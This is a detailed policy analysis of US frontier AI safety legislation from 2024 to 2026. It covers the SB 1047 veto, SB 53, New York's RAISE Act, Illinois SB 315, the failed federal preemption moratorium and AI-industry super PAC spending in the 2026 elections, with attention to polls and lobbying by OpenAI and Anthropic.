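In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security. These are arguments for a broader law, but the law he signed a year later also covers models based on the amount of computing used to train them, so the objection about size cannot have been decisive on its own. The new law differed from the vetoed bill mostly in how much it required of the companies.

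Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) attributes the veto partly to OpenAI's lobbyists. Chris Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, told Politico that Newsom and Hochul were especially sensitive to the risk that their states would lose a share of the AI economy if they passed a strict law. Newsom also had little to fear from voters who disagreed with him, since term limits barred him from running for governor again.

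### The quarrel over the SB 1047 polls

Both sides used polls to claim that Californians agreed with them. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that 59% of voters supported SB 1047 and 20% opposed it. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) shows that 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans supported the bill, and that more Republicans supported it than opposed it.

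The question described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". This wording favoured the bill, since few people would defend a company that had skipped appropriate precautions. But AIPI (2024) also told respondents that opponents thought supporters were fear-mongering and that the bill would create needless red tape, harm innovation and push companies out of the state.

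In August, just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result. The *August 2024 statewide survey polling memo SB 1047* (2024) reports 28% of likely voters in favour, 46% against and 26% neutral. Just before answering, respondents read that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could lead companies to leave, taking investment and jobs with them. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased" and that it was surprising only 46% were opposed.

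AIPI tried to settle the matter by writing a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who was sceptical of AI regulation. They agreed on wording that gave both sides' arguments. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, more than six in ten voters supported the bill. This is the best evidence of the three, because an opponent who helps write the question has good reason to remove wording that favours the other side. The result was also close to AIPI's earlier one, which suggests that the slant in AIPI's own question had not raised support much.

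Most Californians probably had no settled opinion of SB 1047, a technical bill, in August 2024, so each poll measured how people reacted to a description they had just read. The Chamber's poll still gives some idea of how opinion might have moved if opponents had advertised heavily and supporters had not replied. A governor who expected such a campaign could have given the 60% less weight while accepting that the pollsters had counted correctly.

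In AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, 65% of voters backed the bill as it then stood and 25% opposed it. AIPI also reported that voters disagreed with the changes Anthropic was seeking. If that is right, the bill was not weakened in response to public opinion. None of these polls shows how many people would have held a veto against Newsom, which mattered more to his decision than whether support was 59% or 65%.

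### What California and New York passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around that idea. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

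Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which passed with large majorities. In a public letter in August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to have California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. When Newsom signed the bill, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

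New York's legislature had by then passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Its lead sponsor was Alex Bores, whom AI industry super PACs later targeted. The bill would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with California's approach. The final law had no release ban, and its maximum fines were $1 million and $3 million. An earlier version had also required outside audits, but that requirement was dropped during what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls "months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence". New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. Hochul presented the law as a common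 benchmark with California while the federal government lagged behind.

Politico reported that both laws "largely reflect" OpenAI's preferred policies, after substantial input from its lobbyists. Lehane might exaggerate his influence, since lobbyists are paid to have it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, has opposing interests, and OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. He too says that OpenAI weakened New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's, and that the company had worked to weaken SB 53 as well. Because the two men are adversaries, their agreement is stronger evidence of OpenAI's influence than either account alone. Newsom's spokesperson rejected the suggestion, saying that nobody had "an outsized seat at this table".

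Public opinion did little to prevent the changes in New York. Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI at the time, but very few ranked it among their political priorities. Culpepper would expect business to do well in quiet settings, such as a negotiation between a governor's office and company lobbyists over the size of a fine.

### OpenAI's two positions in Illinois

Illinois senators had several AI bills before them in spring 2026. One was SB 3444, which Bill Cunningham, a Democrat from Chicago, had filed on February 4. It would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, involving either a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by an AI acting without meaningful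 human involvement. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol before release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would have been protected even if its carelessness caused the harm.

Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, reported from the April 9 hearing that SB 3444 was "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill's text supports this, because it gave developers the same two options that OpenAI had asked Newsom for eight months earlier. A developer that had published a protocol could meet the bill's conditions by agreeing to the EU's requirements or by signing an evaluation agreement with a federal agency.

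Criticism built up over the following week. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), published on April 17, also quoted two law professors. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior said that a company's state of mind does not normally matter legally when it does something highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. OpenAI defended the bill at that point. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

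Anthropic was backing a different bill, SB 3261, by the Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen. On May 11, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that put a frontier safety law into SB 315, an unrelated bill left over from the previous year. That week, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote in testimony to the Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that "some took" OpenAI's silence on the liability provision "as an endorsement of a no liability framework". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduced the testimony on May 15 and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315.

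SB 315 then moved quickly, passing the Senate by 52 votes to 5 on May 21 and the House by 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). SB 3444 never got out of committee, and Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI published a safety governance framework designed to match the three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

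### What SB 315 requires

The new law follows California's template and adds an annual audit. From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether the developer has published an adequate framework and complied with it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids tying the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 if it threatens someone's life. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

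The audit drew most of the opposition. NetChoice, a technology trade group, asked Pritzker for a veto because the auditing standards and certifying bodies that the law relies on "simply do not exist". CCIA (2026), another trade association, raised similar objections. The NYU Stern Center replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to build them, and that the law will create the demand for them. The Center also considers the audit modest, because an auditor checks only whether a developer has kept its own promises, and several developers' frameworks are so vague that there is little to check. In Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, likewise says that a company could do everything in its framework, pass its audit and still release something dangerous.

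When Pritzker signed the law on July 6, he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass anything similar and said many of them were "captive to special interests".

Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, had spoken of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited an attack that used AI systems against a water utility, and a mass shooting that he described as inspired by AI. These reasons concern dangers and federal inaction. Polls came up during the hearings, where Wisor told senators that most Illinoisans supported AI regulation, especially to protect minors. But alarming incidents could have led the sponsors to act even if their voters were not worried.

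### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI's explanation that people mistook its silence for support is hard to reconcile with SB 3444. The bill made publishing a safety protocol a condition for getting the liability shield, but did not otherwise require it. Without the shield, a developer had no reason to comply, so OpenAI could hardly have supported the rest of the bill and been indifferent to the shield. It may have expected to give up the shield in negotiations, but Niedermeyer did not say so.

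A wish for one standard across the states explains more. Lehane calls the policy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together work as a national law while Congress is deadlocked. He told Politico that he had modelled it on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which many privacy advocates saw as giveaways. The policy accounts for OpenAI's interest in Illinois, but it doesn't fit well with what the company did there. Neither California nor New York had a liability shield, so a company that wanted matching laws had no reason to back SB 3444 in April. It should also have tried to remove the audits from SB 315, since neither state required them. Calvin had expected OpenAI to do that and was surprised when it endorsed the bill.

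Anthropic's position helps explain both choices. Once Anthropic, a direct competitor, had publicly opposed the shield, OpenAI could no longer present it as something the industry needed. Resisting audits that Anthropic accepted would also have led people to ask what OpenAI had to hide. Accepting the audit did not put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its closest rival, because it would bind both companies equally.

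Embarrassment best explains the timing and tone of OpenAI's disavowal. Experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI could have waited for it to fail without commenting. Instead, it issued a written correction about how people had interpreted its support, which it would have had little reason to do if it did not care about the criticism. However, the critics who can be identified were lawyers, journalists, safety groups and a competitor. There is no sign that many Illinois voters had heard of the bill.

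Lehane told Politico that strong safety rules could help to halt or reverse growing public opposition to AI, and that government involvement gives people confidence in the technology. A lobbyist might say this about any law he had decided to accept, but it is unusual for a company to volunteer that opposition to its industry is growing. The remark also fits Calvin's impression of a "deliberate reset" after earlier tactics had failed. Public concern was probably one reason OpenAI wanted to be seen supporting a safety law. Anthropic's stance and the experts' criticism better explain why OpenAI gave up the shield and accepted audits within about five weeks.

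OpenAI gave up little by changing its position. It abandoned a bill that was already failing and accepted an audit of its own commitments that would not begin until 2028. Given the margins, SB 315 might well have passed without OpenAI's endorsement, although support from two leading developers may have made some votes easier to win. Industry pressure had removed the audits in New York, but in Illinois the trade associations argued against them without OpenAI or Anthropic and failed to stop them.

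### How much of SB 1047 survived

The laws in force are milder than SB 1047, the bill that Californians supported in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, and they differ more from SB 1047 than from one another.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
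| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

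The most important difference is that SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough, while the later laws mainly require developers to follow standards they write themselves. The fines are also small for the companies concerned. For a first violation, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the heavier duties cover, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue. A developer with $20 billion would pay at most 0.005%.

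The later laws did not take away the public's existing right to sue. SB 315 does not limit remedies under other law, so victims of a catastrophe could still bring an ordinary negligence case, though they could not sue over a breach of SB 315 itself. SB 3444 would have blocked many of those negligence cases, so its defeat was important even though the defeat added no new protection.

One provision that Illinois legislators dropped concerned children, the subject on which Wisor had said public support was especially strong. SB 3261, which Miller's report identifies as the origin of SB 315, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 315 has no such provision. Legislators may have meant to deal with the subject in separate bills they were considering on chatbots and minors.

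Judging by the polls, the public got part of what it wanted. AIPI's respondents had favoured safety tests and liability, but the laws require disclosure, incident reports and, in one state, audits. Developers had already promised some of this voluntarily, but they could withdraw those promises. Under the laws, they can be fined for making false statements about safety or failing to follow their safety frameworks.

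Public support was high for the strict bill as well as the mild ones, so it does not explain why some provisions survived and others disappeared. The companies' positions explain this better. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which failed. SB 53 and SB 315 were each endorsed by at least one leading developer, and New York's bill became law after changes that OpenAI had sought. There are too few cases to rule out other explanations. Illinois, for example, passed the strictest of the three laws when more voters were starting to treat AI as a priority, and it had a different governor.

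Public concern may have had more influence on whether states acted at all. Lehane told Politico that regulation was coming in these Democratic-led states and that the only question was "what kind". If he was right, OpenAI lobbied on the assumption that it could not stop a law. That expectation could have come from voters' worries, legislators' own fears or the absence of a federal law.

OpenAI's alignment policy also limits how strict a law it is likely to support in the next states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (July 2026) listed safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits as the essential elements of a state law and warned against "policy creep" beyond them. He argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Wisor wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, which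 would restore part of what SB 1047 had required.

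## The federal attempt to override state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, before any of the three frontier safety laws existed, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. When Congress preempts state rules, it normally replaces them with a federal one, as it did for trucking in 1994. The moratorium would have put nothing in their place, which, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Congress had "never really done before".

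Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a federal override of state AI laws in May 2024. In early 2025 OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asked the Trump administration for one. OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework, though OpenAI's would have been voluntary.

### From the House bill to the Senate vote

The ten-year ban was a small part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a 940-page budget bill that carried much of President Trump's agenda and passed the House by one vote on May 22. Opposition to the ban picked up only afterwards, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on June 3 that she had not known the ban was in it and would vote no if the bill came back with the ban still included. This fits Culpepper's account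 of business power, in which companies do best when few people are paying attention. But the House was voting on a whole budget, so its vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted the ban.

The ban then had to change to get through the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule its provisions must mainly concern the budget. Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025) describes the new version, which Republicans led by Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, released on June 5. It required states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on whether provisions comply with the Byrd Rule, accepted the new version, which surprised many insiders.

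Linking the ban to money gave opponents a new argument. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording endangered a $42 billion broadband program as well as the new $500 million. After the parliamentarian reopened her ruling on June 26, Cruz's side changed the text so that states would risk their share of the larger sum only if they took the new money. Obsolete calculated that Montana's share of the program equalled 22% of its state budget, while New York's share equalled 0.3% of its budget. The pressure to accept the ban would therefore have been strongest in rural states, many of them Republican.

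On June 29, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most outspoken Republican critic, agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and voices, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next evening and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, and Trump signed the budget without the ban on July 4, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

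### Who pressed the Senate

| Date in 2025 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | 77 organisations led by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group | Asked congressional leaders to reject the ban |
| May 29 | Common Sense Media and the polling company Echelon Insights | Published a poll of 1,022 voters in which 59% opposed the ban |
| By late June | 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors | Opposed the ban publicly |
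| June 25 | Blackburn and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican | Asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to remove it |
| June 29–30 | 130 organisations | Warned that the "burden" wording could defeat child-safety laws |
| June 30 | Listeners to a podcast by Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide | Contacted their senators about 9,000 times |

CalMatters reported that the opposition also included the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta helped fund, planned to spend at least $1 million on advertising in support of the moratorium. The frontier developers were divided. OpenAI's Lehane posted in support of preemption, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

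Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) shows opposition in both parties, with Republicans against the provision by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media was campaigning against the ban, and some of its questions gave only one side of the argument. For example, 81% agreed with a statement that AI brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 59% comes from a more direct question and is easier to trust. Another 52% said that the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, but that answer didn't commit them to anything, and probably few of them followed the bill closely enough to hold a senator accountable for the vote.

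### What moved the deciding senators

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If all 47 Democrats voted for the amendment to remove the moratorium, it still needed four Republican votes, because a tie would have defeated it. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed the moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2025) also named Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the most ardent opponents, although later counts left him out. Blackburn's deal with Cruz therefore seemed to give the moratorium enough votes to survive. When she withdrew from the deal, the count was about 50–50, and Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on to the amendment.

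Accounts differ on why Blackburn changed her mind. According to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis went on Bannon's show on the morning of June 30 and attacked the compromise as "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Bannon then phoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support, and she announced her withdrawal at about 8pm. Jason Van Beek, who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Nguyen that events had gone roughly as Bannon and Davis described. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

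IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, instead traces Blackburn's reversal to the letter from 130 organisations about the "burden" wording. Cruz would not remove the wording, and she walked away. Her own explanation fits this account better. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said the "current language" was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Bannon and Davis also had an obvious reason to exaggerate their part. Both accounts could still be true, since the letter could have given Blackburn a reason to leave and the callers could have made leaving safer for her.

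The Echelon poll cannot explain the timing of her reversal, because it had been public for a month when she agreed to the compromise. Between Sunday and Monday, the text of the ban and the intensity of the campaign against it changed, but Tennessee voters' views of AI did not. The poll may still have made it easier for her to reverse herself, since it showed that her own party's voters were on the side she was joining.

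The 9,000 contacts are also a weak measure of public concern. Davis said they came from 3,000 people, roughly one American adult in 90,000, who were responding to a broadcast that urged them to call. If the contacts had been divided equally among all senators, each would have received 90. They reflect activism by a small, organised audience, although Republican senators had reason to fear that audience in a primary election.

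### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

By about 10pm on June 30, the amendment had roughly the 51 votes it needed. Cruz's side still hoped Trump would publicly endorse the moratorium and bring Republicans back. Davis says he urged Trump's aides to keep the president out of it, and Trump made no statement during the night. At about 4am the remaining Republicans gave up. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

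Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. He acknowledged that many senators did not want to vote on the question at all (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). Once it was clear the moratorium would lose, voting for it could achieve nothing, and an opponent could use that vote in an advertisement. A better estimate of the real opposition starts with the 47 Democrats and adds Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Paul and Johnson, which makes 52. Three more Republicans had expressed doubts, so a close vote might have ended with between 51 and 55 in favour of removal.

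*Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) quotes Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that the vote showed how unpopular unregulated AI was among voters. Senators' rush to the winning side partly supports her claim, because it suggests that almost none of them wanted to defend the moratorium in a campaign. But they could have been thinking of Bannon's listeners or their own governors rather than voters in general.

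The narrow margin in the House gave Republican leaders another reason to give up the provision. The final bill passed by 218 votes to 214, so two more Republican defections would have produced a tie and defeated Trump's budget. Greene had already threatened to defect. The leaders had little to gain by testing her threat, though Van Beek doubted that she could have held out alone against pressure from the president and her party.

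### States' rights, distrust of Big Tech and the polls

A rival explanation is that state officials and conservative leaders defeated the moratorium for their own reasons, and that the polls only made their opposition easier to defend. Governors and attorneys general stood to lose power whatever their voters thought. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the provision "federal overreach", and Greene called it a violation of states' rights. They would probably have objected even if the public had favoured the moratorium.

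States' rights explain the size of the coalition better than they explain the position of Marsha Blackburn, the decisive senator. She had proposed a two-year pause before she accepted a five-year one, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so she did not object in principle to Congress restraining the states. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, she says that states must be free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. She objected that the moratorium would remove protections without replacing them.

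In AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium, instead attributes its defeat to Republicans' "animus surrounding Big Tech", which he calls "the differentiating factor". Many conservatives had distrusted the large technology companies since the COVID-19 pandemic, when they accused social media platforms of suppressing their views. That anger was older than public concern about AI, and it is a confounder because it could have led both Republican voters to oppose the ban in the Echelon poll and Republican politicians to oppose it in the Senate.

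In her July 1 statement, Blackburn mentioned children, Tennessee's creative artists and conservatives, but no poll. But her emphasis on children matched the worry that voters shared most widely. In the Echelon poll, 93% were concerned about children seeing sexualised AI content. Opponents of the moratorium had many arguments to choose from, and they put forward the one that almost nobody would publicly dispute. Public concern probably helped by making the moratorium hard to defend, while organised groups and a few senators got it removed.

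### Preemption without Congress

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the vote to keep trying. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 19, Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws. This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

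A YouGov poll that month for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found 57% of Americans against using the defense bill this way and 19% in favour. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, a collection of polls compiled by a group that favours regulation, shows that Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%. About a third had no view, so a Republican who backed preemption was going against a plurality of the party's voters but not a majority. The attempt failed, and the coalition against it included many people who had opposed the summer moratorium.

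On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to pursue the same aim without Congress. The order could not cancel state laws, but it directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also revived Cruz's method by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the federal broadband money.

The administration added to that pressure in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither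 the president nor the commission had the power to override state laws.

Public opposition had less effect on these measures because they didn't require a recorded vote in Congress. The measures may have partly worked in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, though the lawsuits may not have been the only reason. New York and Illinois still enacted AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 seven months later.

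### The price of a federal law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had championed the moratorium in the House, published a new proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

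The trade did not satisfy critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that fought the 2025 moratorium, had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's state before the draft appeared. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas and leave state laws that protect minors in place.

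In the Senate, Cruz and Thune were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their September draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The draft would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court.

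| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on nearly all | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause for states that take new funding, with exemptions | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Safety frameworks and audits, with daily fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports |
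| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override, with details unsettled | Duty of care; government could block a release |

Supporters of preemption clearly had to offer more to get it, but public opposition is not the only possible reason. A budget bill needs 50 senators and the vice president, whereas an ordinary bill needs 60 senators. Once Republicans gave up on the budget route, they needed at least seven Democrats, who would have asked for duties on developers whatever the polls showed. Obernolte had also seen the case for a trade before the public fight began. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he said in February 2025. A few months later he backed a bill that would have preempted state laws without putting anything in their place. The defeat of that bill seems to have led him back to his earlier view.

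The 2026 House proposals would also add less to developers' obligations than the table suggests, because state laws already require similar frameworks, reports and audits. The Senate draft would add much more. Its duty of care and its power to stop a release resemble provisions of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and no state has since enacted such provisions.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Advertisements in her state and her colleagues' objections had been pushing her toward this position since June. But she changed her position soon after the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of the House from January and more bargaining power. The timing suggests that the election mattered more to this concession than the advertisements.

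No federal law overriding state AI laws had passed by November 29, 2026, so public and organised opposition can take credit for at least a delay. The House's ban would have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing the frontier safety laws they passed in the following year. Those laws then became the starting point for the federal drafts, so any later deal had to provide at least as much protection or openly take some away.

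## The 2026 elections and the White House's change of tone

When senators abandoned the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, they could only guess how voters would react if they kept it. The 2026 elections gave politicians their first real evidence of how voters respond to AI policy. AI companies, their executives and their investors paid for advertising in dozens of congressional races, and a Democratic primary in Manhattan became a direct fight over AI regulation.

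### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2025 it promised to keep Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says groups like this spend partly to send a signal to other politicians.

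A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and backed Bores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money did not go to elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from Federal Election Commission records that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. About $8.1 million of that came from Leading the Future, which leaves roughly $13 million from Public First.

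| Who paid | Purpose | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | $8 million |
| Public First | Elect Bores | $13 million |
| Other groups that favour AI regulation | Elect Bores | $5–6 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York | Elect Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly, won on June 23 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. The Bloomberg money, reported in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, had no evident connection to AI. That money and the spending on attacks against Bores totaled about $18 million, almost exactly what the pro-regulation groups spent supporting him. Lasher also had the endorsements of Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

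Bores's supporters argue that the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Bores did rise a long way from March, when Leading the Future's own poll and one for another candidate, George Conway, both had him at 11%. Public First's poll had him at 20%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

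But Lasher rose further, from 6% in Leading the Future's poll, or 19% in Public First's, to 39%, and no AI network was attacking him. Leading candidates usually gain as undecided voters make up their minds and weaker rivals fade. Bores may also have gained from voters who resented the attacks, or from the $18 million of advertising supporting him, but the polls can't separate the two effects.

Both Bores and Lasher supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* points out. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. Dean Ball, the sceptic of regulation who had helped write the joint poll on SB 1047 and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

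Leading the Future got the defeat it had spent money to bring about, but there is little sign that it also frightened other politicians, as it had wanted to. Four weeks before the New York primary, the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, although the bill's supporters had less to fear because OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate on the same day as the New York primary. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had made the AI industry's political money a campaign issue.

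A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* also quotes Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, calling the result "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory". Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Some deterrence could still have gone unseen, because a legislator who quietly decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record of it.

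### How the AI networks did in November

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3. By then, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The two main networks had spent most of their money on primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races as of late October.

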